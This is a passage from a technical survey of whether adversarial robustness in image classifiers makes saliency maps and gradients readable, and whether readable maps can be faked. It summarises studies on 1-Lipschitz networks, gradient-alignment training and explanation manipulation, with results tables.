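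| Regime | Response to off-manifold noise | Response to on-manifold noise | Accuracy | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | Strong | Moderate | High | Noisy |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Weak | Nearly unchanged | Still high | Readable |
| Excessive robustness | Very weak | Falling | Drops steeply | Less readable again |

Readability thus rises and then falls as a network becomes less sensitive. Srinivas and colleagues found the same decline on a version of ImageNet with 64-by-64 images. A noisy map can therefore come from a network that is too sensitive or one that is not sensitive enough, although the second kind can be identified by its poor accuracy. The diffusion model is only a stand-in for the ideal classifier, whose gradient nobody can compute for real photographs.

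Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) had already found a similar pattern in skin cancer images. In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, they trained ResNet-18s on 2,400 photographs of melanomas, moles and benign growths, using ℓ2 attacks with various budgets. The standard network's maps were noisy. For one image, the map mostly showed hairs on the skin when the training budget was 1, and larger budgets shifted the brightness to the lesion. Maps were generally clearest with budgets between 3 and 5 and very noisy at 8 or more. Even a budget of 8, spread evenly over a photograph, changes each pixel value by only about 5 on a scale of 0 to 255.

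The return of noise fits the regime of excessive robustness, but the study is too informal to confirm it. Margeloiu and colleagues judged the maps by eye and did not measure how the networks responded on and off the manifold. The best budget also varied between images, as a budget of 4 gave clear maps for three of their examples and a noisy one for the fourth. Networks that differed only in their random seed produced noticeably different maps.

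An experiment by Margeloiu and colleagues suggests that maps can become cleaner without the network becoming more robust. They took an adversarially trained network, froze its early layers and continued to train the later ones on ordinary images. The maps became less noisy, and in one version accuracy rose by 3%. Training on ordinary images does not reward robustness, so greater robustness is unlikely to have made the maps cleaner. Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that robust early layers are enough to produce a clean map, which would fit the smoother first-layer filters that Chen and colleagues found in some robust networks.

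### Gradients that point to the nearest boundary

In a standard network, the gradient at an image is often a poor guide to the nearest decision boundary. If it pointed straight there, the one-step attack would do as well as PGD. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) argues that the gradients of robust networks are better guides because their boundaries are smoother. The "normal" is the direction perpendicular to the boundary. If the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance, the saliency map at an image differs from the normal at the nearest boundary by at most λ times the distance to that boundary.

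Robustness alone would loosen this bound. A robust network has a more distant boundary, so the gradient can change more along the way. The bound becomes tighter only if the network is also smoother, with λ falling by a larger factor than the distance grows.

Wang and colleagues compared the gradient at each image with the gradient at the nearest adversarial example they could find. On ImageNet, the average ℓ2 difference was 8.48 for a standard network, 0.41 for one trained against ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 3, and 1.61 for one trained against ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 8/255. Part of this drop may only reflect the shorter gradients of robust networks, because shorter vectors at the same angle differ by less. Closer agreement between the two gradients correlated positively with two measures of how well the saliency map picks out the object (0.40 and 0.46), hardly at all with a third (0.07),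 and negatively with a fourth (−0.19).

A gradient that points straight at the decision boundary may still be unreadable, because the smallest change that crosses the boundary could be a faint pattern that means nothing to people. *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues, 2022) studies networks designed so that this change is meaningful. A function f is 1-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than the distance the input moves. The sign of f gives the class, so an attacker must move an image x by at least |f(x)| to change its class, which makes |f(x)| a proven lower bound on robustness.

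They train these networks with a loss based on optimal transport, the problem of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. For two classes of images, the solution pairs each image of one class with a partner in the other. The loss rewards high scores for one class and low scores for the other, with an extra penalty for images too close to the boundary. If the classes don't overlap, the margin in this penalty is small enough and training finds the exact optimum, the geometry is simple:

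1. Between an image and its partner, the score changes at the fastest rate a 1-Lipschitz function allows, which is 1 per unit of distance.
2. The gradient at the image therefore has length 1 and lies on the straight line to the partner.
3. After a distance of |f(x)| along this line, the score reaches zero. No shorter change could bring it there, so this point is the nearest adversarial example.

In this ideal case, the gradient is the difference between two real images, scaled to length 1, so it is unlikely to look like static. An attacker who follows it starts to turn the image into a member of the other class. In examples from Serrurier and colleagues, a 0 becomes a 5 and a face's open mouth closes.

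The table compares 1-Lipschitz networks with ordinary ones of similar architecture. Fidelity is the correlation between how bright a set of pixels is in the map and how much the score drops when noise replaces those pixels. Instability measures how much the ranking of pixels differs between similar images. Each cell gives the value for plain saliency maps from the ordinary network, then from the 1-Lipschitz one.

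| Dataset | Fidelity (higher is better) | Instability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | −0.001 → 0.156 | 0.91 → 0.59 |
| Celebrity faces, moustache or not | 0.052 → 0.244 | 0.77 → 0.51 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.080 → 0.091 | 0.69 → 0.58 |
| ImageNet | 0.004 → 0.240 | 0.74 → 0.60 |

The maps of the 1-Lipschitz networks were better on every dataset, though only marginally more faithful for cats and dogs. On ImageNet, they also matched the regions that people marked as important more closely than the maps of over 100 other networks did. Serrurier and colleagues report that plain maps of these networks are almost identical to their SmoothGrad versions, so averaging is unnecessary. The distance between the two kinds of map was much smaller than in ordinary networks for clothing and faces, but only 10–14% smaller for cats and dogs and for ImageNet.

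The results on ImageNet were the furthest from the ideal case. The 1-Lipschitz ResNet-50 reached 67% accuracy, compared with 75% for the ordinary one, so it was far from separating the classes perfectly. Following its gradient also changed photographs less convincingly, which Serrurier and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of defining a transport plan for every pair of the thousand classes.

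These networks are the clearest case of readable gradients coming with robustness, but their saliency maps still cannot show how robust they are. In the ideal case, the gradient has length 1 at every image, whether the boundary is 0.1 or 10 away. The map shows the direction to the boundary, but the distance can only be read from the score.

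## Does training for readable gradients make a network robust?

If training for robustness makes a network's gradients readable, then training for readable gradients might also make it robust. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ross and Doshi-Velez, 2017) suggested that interpretable networks might be hard to attack. The direct test is to train a network for readable gradients without showing it any attacked images, and then attack it. The best experiment of this kind found a clear improvement in robustness, but it is less clear which property of the network caused it.

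### A penalty on the gradient's direction

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, added a second term to the ordinary cross-entropy loss:

L = −log p_y + λ Σ_c [1 − cos(∇S_c(x), g_c(x))]

Here g_c(x) is a target gradient, a direction in which the image x should change to look more like class c. The cosine is 1 when the gradient of the class score points in the same direction as its target and 0 when the two are perpendicular. The sum covers every class, so each CIFAR-10 image has ten targets. λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the cosine does not depend on the gradient's length, the penalty does not directly reward small gradients.

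Nobody knows the correct targets. Taking them from an adversarially trained network would make the argument circular, so Ganz and colleagues tried four other sources. Three of them choose an image r_c to represent the class and set the target to r_c − x:

- **One image:** r_c is an arbitrary training image of the class, the same for every x.
- **Class mean:** r_c is the average of all training images of the class.
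- **Nearest neighbour:** r_c is the image closest to x in a limited sample from the class.
- **Score-based:** the target comes from a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step.

A diffusion model estimates the direction in which a noisy image x_t becomes more probable, ∇log p(x_t). If the model also receives a class label, it estimates ∇log p(x_t | c), the direction that makes the image more probable as a member of class c. By Bayes' rule, log p(c | x_t) equals log p(x_t | c) + log p(c) − log p(x_t). The middle term does not depend on the image, so it disappears from the gradient:

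∇log p(c | x_t) = ∇log p(x_t | c) − ∇log p(x_t)

The difference between the diffusion model's two estimates is therefore the gradient of a classifier's log-probability. Ganz and colleagues chose a medium noise level because very little noise makes the two estimates almost identical and their difference meaningless, while a lot of noise leaves the target with little relation to the image. They assumed that the class probabilities are about the same for the noisy image as for the clean one.

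### Results under AutoAttack

Ganz and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT), a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The table shows their accuracy on CIFAR-10, first on ordinary images and then under AutoAttack, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Training | ResNet-18: ordinary | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | ViT: ordinary | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
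| Standard | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 80.51% | 0.87% | 0.01% |
| One image | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% | 78.06% | 15.47% | 0.21% |
| Class mean | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% | 78.98% | 13.73% | 0.17% |
| Nearest neighbour | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% | 79.00% | 13.91% | 0.15% |
| Score-based | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% | 85.75% | 61.02% | 22.1% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% | 62.20% | 42.80% | 24.62% |
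| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% | 72.81% | 42.99% | 8.13% |

With score-based targets and no attacked images in training, the ResNet-18's accuracy under the ℓ2 attack was within about a point of the ℓ∞ adversarially trained network's. Under the ℓ∞ attack, it was almost 14 points lower. Ganz and colleagues suggest that the penalty works better against ℓ2 attacks because the cosine is based on Euclidean length. At a larger ℓ2 budget of 1.0, the ResNet-18's accuracy was 30.43%, compared with 25.26% and 18.81% for the two adversarially trained networks.

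Gradient masking is unlikely to explain these gains, because one of AutoAttack's four attacks needs no gradients. However, its developers, Croce and Hein, recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test for a new defence.

The comparison with adversarial training sometimes favored the new method because the adversarially trained networks were weak baselines. On STL, a dataset with only 5,000 training images, score-based targets gave 43.53% accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack of 4/255, against 28.30% for ℓ∞ adversarial training. But adversarial training needs a lot of data, and on STL it reached only 54.90% accuracy on ordinary images. The adversarially trained transformers also had low accuracy on ordinary images. On Tiny ImageNet, compared with standard training, score-based targets raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 2.37% to 25.21% in the ℓ2 norm but only from zero to 5.50% in the ℓ∞ norm.

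The results for the transformers trained with the three simpler targets fit least well with the idea that readable gradients imply robustness. Their accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack stayed close to zero. To check whether the penalty had made their gradients readable, Ganz and colleagues ran attacks with a large budget and looked for visible features of the target class. They report that the three simpler targets gave the transformers more aligned gradients than standard training, and that score-based targets gave the best-aligned ones. So a visible improvement in alignment brought some robustness in the ℓ2 norm and practically none in the ℓ∞ norm. The penalty was much weaker in these networks, with λ = 0.1 compared with 3 for the score-based transformer, which may be part of the reason.

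Ganz and colleagues also varied λ while keeping the score-based targets. As λ increased, the altered images looked more like their target classes and the networks became more robust. This is good evidence that the penalty causes the robustness, but weaker evidence that readability does, because a stronger penalty also strengthens its other effects. Robustness also did not always increase with readability. The adversarially trained transformers had less readable gradients than the score-based one, yet the one trained against ℓ∞ attacks was slightly more robust to those attacks.

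Finally, they added the penalty to existing robust training methods. With ℓ2 adversarial training of a ResNet-18, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 60.82% to 61.73% in the ℓ2 norm and from 19.63% to 23.52% in the ℓ∞ norm. With TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for clean and attacked images, it rose from 57.41% to 62.66% in the ℓ2 norm and from 43.54% to 45.78% in the ℓ∞ norm. The largest gains were against the kind of attack that the training had not used. But such gains are not specific to readable gradients. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, found that adding a penalty on the size of the gradients to adversarial training also improves robustness.

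### Earlier attempts and the attacks they faced

Ross and Doshi-Velez had also penalized the size of the loss gradient, by adding its squared length to the training loss. This technique dates from the early 1990s and is called double backpropagation. The resulting gradients looked smoother and more intuitive, although they said they could make no quantitative claim about this.

Ross and Doshi-Velez used attacks that were weak by later standards, mostly one-step attacks on MNIST, house numbers and letters in various typefaces. The penalised networks resisted adversarial examples made for other networks, but Ross and Doshi-Velez noted that these networks seemed vulnerable to attacks that used their own gradients. They also tried iterated attacks and asked 11 people to label the altered digits. Participants gave the same wrong label as the network to 16.4% of the digits that fooled a penalised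 network, compared with 2.0% for a standard network. To fool a penalised network, the attacker therefore more often had to change what the digit looked like, which is a kind of robustness that accuracy doesn't measure.

Chan, Tay and colleagues (2019) later tested the same kind of penalty on CIFAR-10 in *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*. Ten steps of PGD reduced the penalised network's accuracy to zero. However, the network classified 95.7% of ordinary images correctly, slightly more than the standard network did, so the penalty may have been too weak to have much effect.

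Chan and colleagues proposed a different method, JARN, which trains the loss gradient to look like a photograph. It borrows the idea of a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce images that another cannot tell from real ones:

1. Add a little random noise to a training image and compute the gradient of the loss at that image.
2. Pass the gradient through a small adaptor, which maps its values into the range of ordinary pixel values.
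3. Train a second network, the discriminator, to tell the adapted gradients from real images.
4. Train the classifier both to classify correctly and to fool the discriminator.

With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, JARN kept 50.0% accuracy under five steps of PGD, 27.6% under ten and 15.5% under twenty. Accuracy was still falling steeply, so a stronger attack would probably have reduced it much further. Training with the random noise alone gave 44.6%, 19.7% and 7.48%, so the noise could account for about half of JARN's robustness at twenty steps.

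JARN looked much better when combined with one-step adversarial training. Accuracy under twenty steps of PGD was then 46.7%, compared with 45.9% for ordinary adversarial training and 0.01% for one-step training alone. But noise may explain part of this gain too. One-step adversarial training is known to fail unless one adds noise before computing the attack, and the comparison did not include one-step training with noise but without JARN.

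Chan and colleagues checked for gradient masking by testing adversarial examples made for other networks, and found them less effective than direct attacks. Their theoretical argument is weaker because it relies on Etmann and colleagues' upper limit, which does not guarantee that an aligned network is robust.

### Is it the direction or the size?

In *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019) trained networks with a loss that rewards a high cosine between the gradient of the correct class's score and a target map, and penalises the gradient's length. The targets were saliency maps from an adversarially trained network, usually cleaned with SmoothGrad and stripped of their small values. For comparison, they also used maps from a standard network, and the adversarially trained network's maps with the pixels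 shuffled, a useful control because shuffling makes the targets meaningless.

The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 under 40 steps of PGD. The "size penalty only" network has no targets, and its penalty covers the gradients of all class scores.

| Training | Ordinary images | ℓ2, 80/255 | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ∞, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.00% | 11.84% | 0.74% | 0.01% |
| Size penalty only | 85.41% | 58.96% | 32.27% | 2.51% |
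| Shuffled maps | 85.70% | 58.20% | 29.19% | 1.87% |
| Standard network's maps | 84.39% | 53.84% | 28.00% | 1.84% |
| Robust network's maps | 85.69% | 63.71% | 46.64% | 14.25% |
| Adversarial training | 90.34% | 75.14% | 59.43% | 25.37% |

Under the ℓ2 attack, shuffled maps produced about 89% of the improvement over standard training that the robust network's maps produced. The share was about 62% under the ℓ∞ attack of 4/255 but only 13% at 8/255, so the content of the targets mattered much more against the larger attack.

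The size of the gradient can't explain this difference. On MNIST, Noack and colleagues shuffled between 10% and 100% of the pixels in the targets. The more they shuffled, the less robust the networks became, even though the gradients shrank. However, shuffled targets may themselves do harm, because they train the network to respond to a meaningless pattern. The researchers also tuned the penalty strengths for the robust network's maps and reused those settings for the others.

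Readability alone may not explain the robustness. The standard network's SmoothGrad maps were sometimes readable too, with the head and neck of a bird visible in one of them, but they worked no better as targets than shuffled ones. The successful targets came from a robust network, so the new network may have copied some of its robustness. Noack and colleagues reply that cleaning the robust network's maps with SmoothGrad usually improved the results, and that on MNIST the new network sometimes beat the network that had supplied the maps. This suggests that more than copying was involved. But they tested only with PGD, which can overestimate a network's robustness. When Croce and Hein ran their improved version of PGD on 43 networks, average accuracy was 54.00% with the usual cross-entropy loss and 48.53% with their own loss.

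A more recent result shows that limiting the size of the gradient alone can make a network nearly as robust as adversarial training does. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, trained a Swin Transformer, a type of vision transformer, on only ordinary ImageNet photographs while penalising the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient. Under AutoAttack, with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255, the network kept 51.58% accuracy, compared with 56.12% for adversarial training and zero for standard training. The method depends on smooth activation functions. A ResNet-50 with ReLU units lost accuracy on ordinary images and gained hardly any robustness, while the same network with a smooth activation function did about as well as with adversarial training. A likely reason is that the gradient of a ReLU network can change abruptly, so a gradient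 that is small at the image may be large nearby.

The penalised transformer's gradients also closely resembled the photographs, although the loss did not reward this. Readability and robustness can therefore both result from making a network smoother and less sensitive. So a penalty meant to make gradients readable might make the network robust by making it smoother.

### What else the alignment penalty changes

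Some of the targets in Ganz and colleagues' loss imply a distance to the decision boundary, although the loss has no explicit term for it. Suppose the gradient of S_c pointed exactly towards the class mean r_c at every possible image. Moving around r_c at a constant distance would then never change S_c, because the movement would always be perpendicular to the gradient, so S_c could depend only on the distance to r_c. If all the scores fell with distance in the same way, the network would choose the class with the nearest mean, and the boundary between two classes would lie halfway between their means.

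Such a classifier would be too crude for photographs, and the penalty applies only at training images, where the network satisfies it imperfectly. The penalty still pushes the network towards broad, smooth regions with boundaries far from the typical member of each class. That could make the network robust whether or not a person would recognise the class mean. It may also explain why, in the ResNet-18, one arbitrary image per class worked better as the target than the nearest neighbour, since a fixed target changes more smoothly from image to image.

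The score-based targets are the gradients of an ideal classifier of *noisy* images, and a classifier can succeed on noisy images only if it largely ignores faint, fine patterns. A network that imitates these gradients may become somewhat insensitive to such patterns too. This could bring back, in a milder form, the circularity that Ganz and colleagues avoided by rejecting adversarially trained networks.

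A toy experiment by Ganz and colleagues shows the change in margin directly. They placed two classes in six alternating clusters along a straight line in the plane, with neighbouring centres about 45 units apart. Attacks could move a point by up to 15 units in ℓ2 distance, too little to turn a typical point of one class into a point of the other. A standard network classified every clean test point correctly and every attacked one wrongly, because its boundary ran close beside the line. A network trained with nearest-neighbour targets, which point along the line, had 75.5% accuracy under attack and a boundary much further from the data. Alignment here means that the gradient points along the line, which fits the off-manifold explanation (see "Why would robustness make gradients readable?"). But the cosine between gradient and target would be just as high if the boundary crossed the line at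 a right angle one unit from a cluster, within easy reach of an attack. The wider margin made the network robust, and the training happened to produce both the margin and the alignment.

### Inducing readable gradients and observing them

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues write that one can easily tell a vulnerable network from a robust one by looking at its gradients. This was true of the networks they compared, which had either standard training or training for robustness. But a network with an unfamiliar defence may have readable gradients for some reason other than robustness, so its gradients alone don't show that it is robust.

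Training experiments show what happens when researchers induce readable gradients by a particular method, but someone inspecting a finished network needs to know how often fragile networks have readable gradients. Suppose that 20 of 100 defended networks are robust and that all 20 have readable gradients. If 8 of the 80 fragile networks also have them, a network with readable gradients has a 71% chance of being robust (20 out of 28). If 40 of them do, the chance is 33% (20 out of 60). The experiments of Ganz and colleagues would give the same results in both cases, because they don't cover readable gradients that arise in other ways (see "Can a fragile network have a readable saliency map?").

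The effect on robustness can depend on whether training uses the signed gradients or only their absolute values. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained networks to concentrate their gradients on the edges in a photograph, without penalising the gradients' size. Aligning the signed gradients of the class scores with the edges gave about 60% of the robustness of adversarial training. Aligning only the absolute values, which are what a saliency map usually shows, also changed the map but gave no robustness.

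## Can a fragile network have a readable saliency map?

A fragile network can have a readable saliency map. For maps of a class score, a few lines of algebra are enough to construct such a network. The construction changes the map but leaves every probability, and therefore every adversarial example, the same.

### Adding the same function to every score

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, start from softmax, the usual rule for turning scores into probabilities:

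p_i = e^(S_i) / Σ_j e^(S_j)

Take any function g of the image and add g(x) to the score of every class.

1. Each exponential, above and below the line, gains the same factor e^(g(x)). The factor cancels, so every probability stays the same at every possible image.
2. The gradient of each class score becomes ∇S_i + ∇g. Since g can be anything, the map can show almost anything.
3. The loss gradient, −∇S_y + Σ_j p_j ∇S_j, gains −∇g + Σ_j p_j ∇g. The probabilities add up to 1, so these two terms cancel.

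Suppose an image has two pixels and the scores of two classes have gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so only the first pixel affects the scores. Adding 5x₂ to both scores gives a second network, with gradients (1, 5) and (−1, 5). In either class's map, the second pixel is now five times as bright as the first. But the difference between the gradients is still (2, 0). If the first class leads by 1, the attacker has to lower the first pixel by 0.5 for either network, and changing the second pixel doesn't affect the lead.

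The same trick can give a fragile network a map that traces the object. Let g be a large constant times the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels. Its derivative is zero in flat parts of the photograph and large at edges, so the map of any class score looks like an outline drawing. PGD would still reduce a standard network's accuracy to about zero.

In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) added the same term to every pre-softmax score of VGG19, a network trained on ImageNet. The term was 10 times the sum of the activations in the top left position of the last pooling layer. Grad-CAM heatmaps computed from the scores then highlighted the top left corner, whether the photograph showed a football or a dog. Heatmaps computed from the probabilities did not change. Because the added term has no effect on the loss, further training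 would not remove it, and Lerma and Lucas think the problem could conceivably arise unintentionally.

A map of the class score can therefore change arbitrarily while robustness stays fixed. This objection applies to maps in the style of Simonyan and colleagues, which show the gradient of a single score. It doesn't apply to maps of the loss, of a class probability or of the difference between two scores. Some of the main evidence is therefore unaffected, because Tsipras and colleagues plotted loss gradients.

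Adversarial training does not protect score maps from manipulation either. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) claims that the gradients of robust classifiers resist arbitrary manipulation because the attack used in training depends on those gradients. But PGD on the usual loss follows the loss gradient, which does not change when the same function of the input is added to every class score. Anyone can add such a function to an adversarially trained network and change its score maps without affecting its robustness.

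The objection also applies to the penalty that Ganz and colleagues used to train for readable gradients, because that penalty acts on the gradients of class scores. Three of their four targets have the form r_c − x, and the −x part is the same for every class. A network could therefore lower the penalty by adding the same term to every class score, with a gradient that is a large multiple of −x. If r_c is perpendicular to x and 0.3 times as long, −x has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the target. Their ResNet-18 did become more robust, so training cannot have lowered the penalty through this shortcut alone. The shortcut may be one reason the transformers gained so little from these targets.

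### A model of the images inside the classifier

If ordinary training leaves the shared part of the scores open, it is puzzling that score gradients have any structure at all. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier contains an implicit model of the images themselves. They read the scores as a joint density of images and classes:

p(x, i) = e^(S_i(x)) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the total equal to 1. Working out the probability of each class for a given image from this density gives back the softmax rule, so the reading is consistent with how the network classifies. If all classes are equally common, it also follows that

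∇ log p(x | i) = ∇S_i(x)

The gradient of a class score is then the direction that makes the image more typical of the class under the implicit model. Adding the same term g(x) to every class score multiplies the density of image x by e^(g(x)) in every class, before Z rescales the total. This changes how plausible x is as an image but not its class probabilities, and ordinary training rewards only getting the class probabilities right.

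On this reading, a score gradient is readable when the implicit model is close to the real distribution of images. Srinivas and Fleuret tested this with score matching, which fits the gradients of a log-density to data without computing Z. It minimises the average of

trace(∇²S_i) + ½‖∇S_i‖²

The first term measures curvature. To save computation, Srinivas and Fleuret estimated it by adding a little noise to the image and recording how much the score changed, so the training favours scores that drop when noise is added. They also trained one network with the curvature term reversed, to make the implicit model worse, and another with a penalty on the gradient's size.

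To judge the implicit models, they started from random inputs, followed the gradient to increase a class score, and used a separately trained classifier to identify the class of the result. The table shows results for ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes.

| Training | Test accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
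| Curvature term reversed | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

The saliency maps broadly followed the same order. Those from score matching and the gradient penalty looked most readable, and those from the reversed training were the noisiest. The standard network's implicit model was poor because it gave noisy copies of images a higher density than the real images.

Srinivas and Fleuret also took the pixels that each map ranked lowest and replaced them with the image's average value. The standard network kept more of its accuracy when they chose the pixels with the score-matched or penalised network's maps than with its own. The other two networks' maps were therefore informative about which pixels matter in the photographs, even for a network that had not produced them.

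The results support a link between the implicit model and readability, but smoothness could explain both. The gradient penalty is not explicitly designed to model images, yet it beat score matching in the table. With other settings, score matching reached 85.64%. Srinivas and Fleuret did not attack these networks, and they only conjectured that score matching might have effects similar to those of adversarial training.

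In principle, a network can have a good implicit model and still be a fragile classifier. The joint density is the product of p(x), which describes how plausible the image is, and p(i | x), which determines the class. One could combine an excellent p(x) with the class probabilities of a standard network. If the gradient of log p(x) dominated, the score map would be readable, but the combined network would be as easy to attack as the standard one.

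### Can someone manipulate the loss gradient too?

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, took networks already trained on ImageNet and trained them further with an extra penalty that pushed their heatmaps towards a chosen pattern. With one penalty, a ResNet-50's Grad-CAM heatmaps highlighted the border of the picture. By their criterion this worked on 97.3% of 10,000 test images, while accuracy fell only from 76.1% to 74.2%. With another penalty, the heatmap for "African elephant" highlighted a fire engine elsewhere in the picture, and the heatmap for "fire engine" highlighted the elephant.

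Heo and colleagues worked with maps based on class scores and did not measure loss gradients. A shared term would be enough to move every map to the border, and it would leave the loss gradient alone. It could not produce the swap. If the score gradients of two classes exchange places, their difference changes sign, and the loss gradient must change as well. (This is exact only for plain gradients, whereas Heo and colleagues swapped heatmaps.)

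They also manipulated an adversarially trained ResNet-50 while continuing its adversarial training. Its accuracy under PGD held up, but its Grad-CAM heatmaps moved to the border. So a network can keep its measured robustness while its saliency map becomes misleading.

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved a more general result that does cover the loss gradient. Suppose that images have D pixel values and the data lie on a d-dimensional manifold. For any classifier with bounded derivatives, there is another that gives the same output everywhere on the manifold but whose gradient there approximates any chosen picture. After rescaling, the mean squared error between the gradient and the picture is at most d/D. With 1,024 pixels and a ten-dimensional manifold, this bound is about 0.01. The chosen picture may differ from image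 to image, so the gradient could trace the object in each.

They illustrate this with a bank that scores loan applicants by gender (1 or −1) and income, with weights 0.9 and 0.1. The bank adds a third input, taxes, which always equal 0.4 times income. It can then add 1000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the score, which is zero for every real applicant. The weights on gender, income and taxes become 0.9, 400.1 and −1000, so gender now seems irrelevant. Because a single score decides between two outcomes, the score is itself the lead of one outcome over the other, so changing the score's gradient also changes the gradient of the loss.

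Unlike adding a shared term, this manipulation changes the classifier's output on inputs away from the data, which an attacker is free to use. An applicant with gender 1 and income 1 has a score of 1 under both the original classifier and the manipulated one. The applicant's ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary is about 1.1 in the original classifier. It is about 0.0009 in the manipulated one, because a false tax figure that is off by 0.001 is enough to reach the boundary. The manipulation therefore changes the map and makes the classifier over a thousand times more fragile for this applicant.

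Anders and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 network so that its saliency maps showed the number 42. The maps' structural similarity to the target was around 0.8, and accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. They did not test robustness. The maps also came from class scores, so a term shared by all the classes may have produced part of the change.

A loss gradient can also change a lot when the loss hardly changes anywhere. Srinivas and Fleuret add a low, fast ripple to the loss, like the one used earlier to explain noisy maps. Suppose we add such a ripple, 0.001 high, to the lead of a fragile two-class network, but make it a sine of the neighbour differences described above instead of the pixels. The lead moves by at most 0.001, so nearly all adversarial examples survive. Yet the loss gradient gains an outline of the object, whose strength varies from image to image. An attacker who followed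 this gradient would mostly be following the ripple, so the network would have gradient masking as well as a readable map.

An attacker can change the map without changing the network. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered photographs almost invisibly until their maps matched a chosen target. For example, a photograph of a dog received the map of a cat. They did this to 100 ImageNet photographs for each of six types of map. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the network's output was around 0.001. They attribute this to the curvature of the surfaces on which the output is constant. The gradient is perpendicular to such a surface, so it can turn sharply as the image moves along it.

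Dombrowski and colleagues did not test loss gradients, but the curvature argument should also apply to them. Smoothing the network when computing the map, or using SmoothGrad, largely restored the original map. A readable map that disappears after a tiny change to the photograph is poor evidence about the network.

### Adversarial training with a small budget

Ordinary adversarial training with a small perturbation budget can also produce a fragile network with readable gradients, without anyone designing it to be so. Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 and attacked them with ten steps of PGD.

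| Training | Ordinary images | PGD, 4/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.88% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, 1/255 | 90.95% | 34.33% | 4.53% |
| Adversarial, 2/255 | 90.88% | 50.76% | 14.41% |
| Adversarial, 4/255 | 89.79% | 61.28% | 27.30% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 87.25% | 73.99% | 47.37% |

Aggarwal and colleagues judged their example images by eye and found that the gradients of all the adversarially trained networks aligned well with the object, including those of the network trained at 1/255. Attacking these networks with a larger budget of 32/255 often produced images that resembled another class, such as a cat that turned into a dog, while attacking the standard network only added noise.

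If "robust" means robust at the usual budget of 8/255, the network trained at 1/255 is fragile but has readable gradients. It fails on more than 95% of the attacked images, and a stronger attack than ten-step PGD would probably lower its accuracy further.

It is still much more robust than a standard network, which keeps practically no accuracy at 4/255, while this one keeps about a third. Aggarwal and colleagues do not report results for attacks at 1/255, the budget used in training, but accuracy there should be at least as high, because every change allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 4/255. The network is robust to smaller changes, and its readable gradients may well reflect that. Smith and colleagues similarly found that more robust face classifiers generally had gradients with more recognisable structure.

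The case is therefore better described as a matter of degree than as readability without robustness. But someone who has only the map can't tell which perturbation budget a network can withstand, since readable gradients appeared in networks whose accuracy at 8/255 ranged from 4.53% to 47.37%. This matters in practice because stronger attacks later broke some defences with readable gradients (see "What happened when readable gradients were offered as evidence for a defence?").

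A larger training budget also does not always give a better map. Aggarwal and colleagues also used ResNet-50s to locate birds in photographs, with the same overlap rule as Nourelahi and colleagues' stricter test. The standard network succeeded on 60.37% of the photographs. Adversarially trained networks succeeded on 77.93% with a budget of 0.5, 74.55% with a budget of 1 and 69.93% with a budget of 2.

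## What does gradient obfuscation do to a saliency map?

Depending on the defence, masked gradients may produce a saliency map that is blank, differs each time someone computes it, or looks exactly as it would without the defence. A readable map therefore doesn't rule out masking.

### Blank, flickering and unchanged maps

Rounding every pixel value to the nearest of 256 brightness levels does not change an ordinary 8-bit photograph, so adding this step in front of a classifier changes none of its predictions on such photographs. But the rounding function is flat between jumps, so its derivative there is zero and the saliency map turns completely black, whether the classifier is robust or fragile. Thermometer encoding, an example of shattered gradients, has the same effect. Averaging does not restore the map, because the defence is not random and SmoothGrad would only average zeros.

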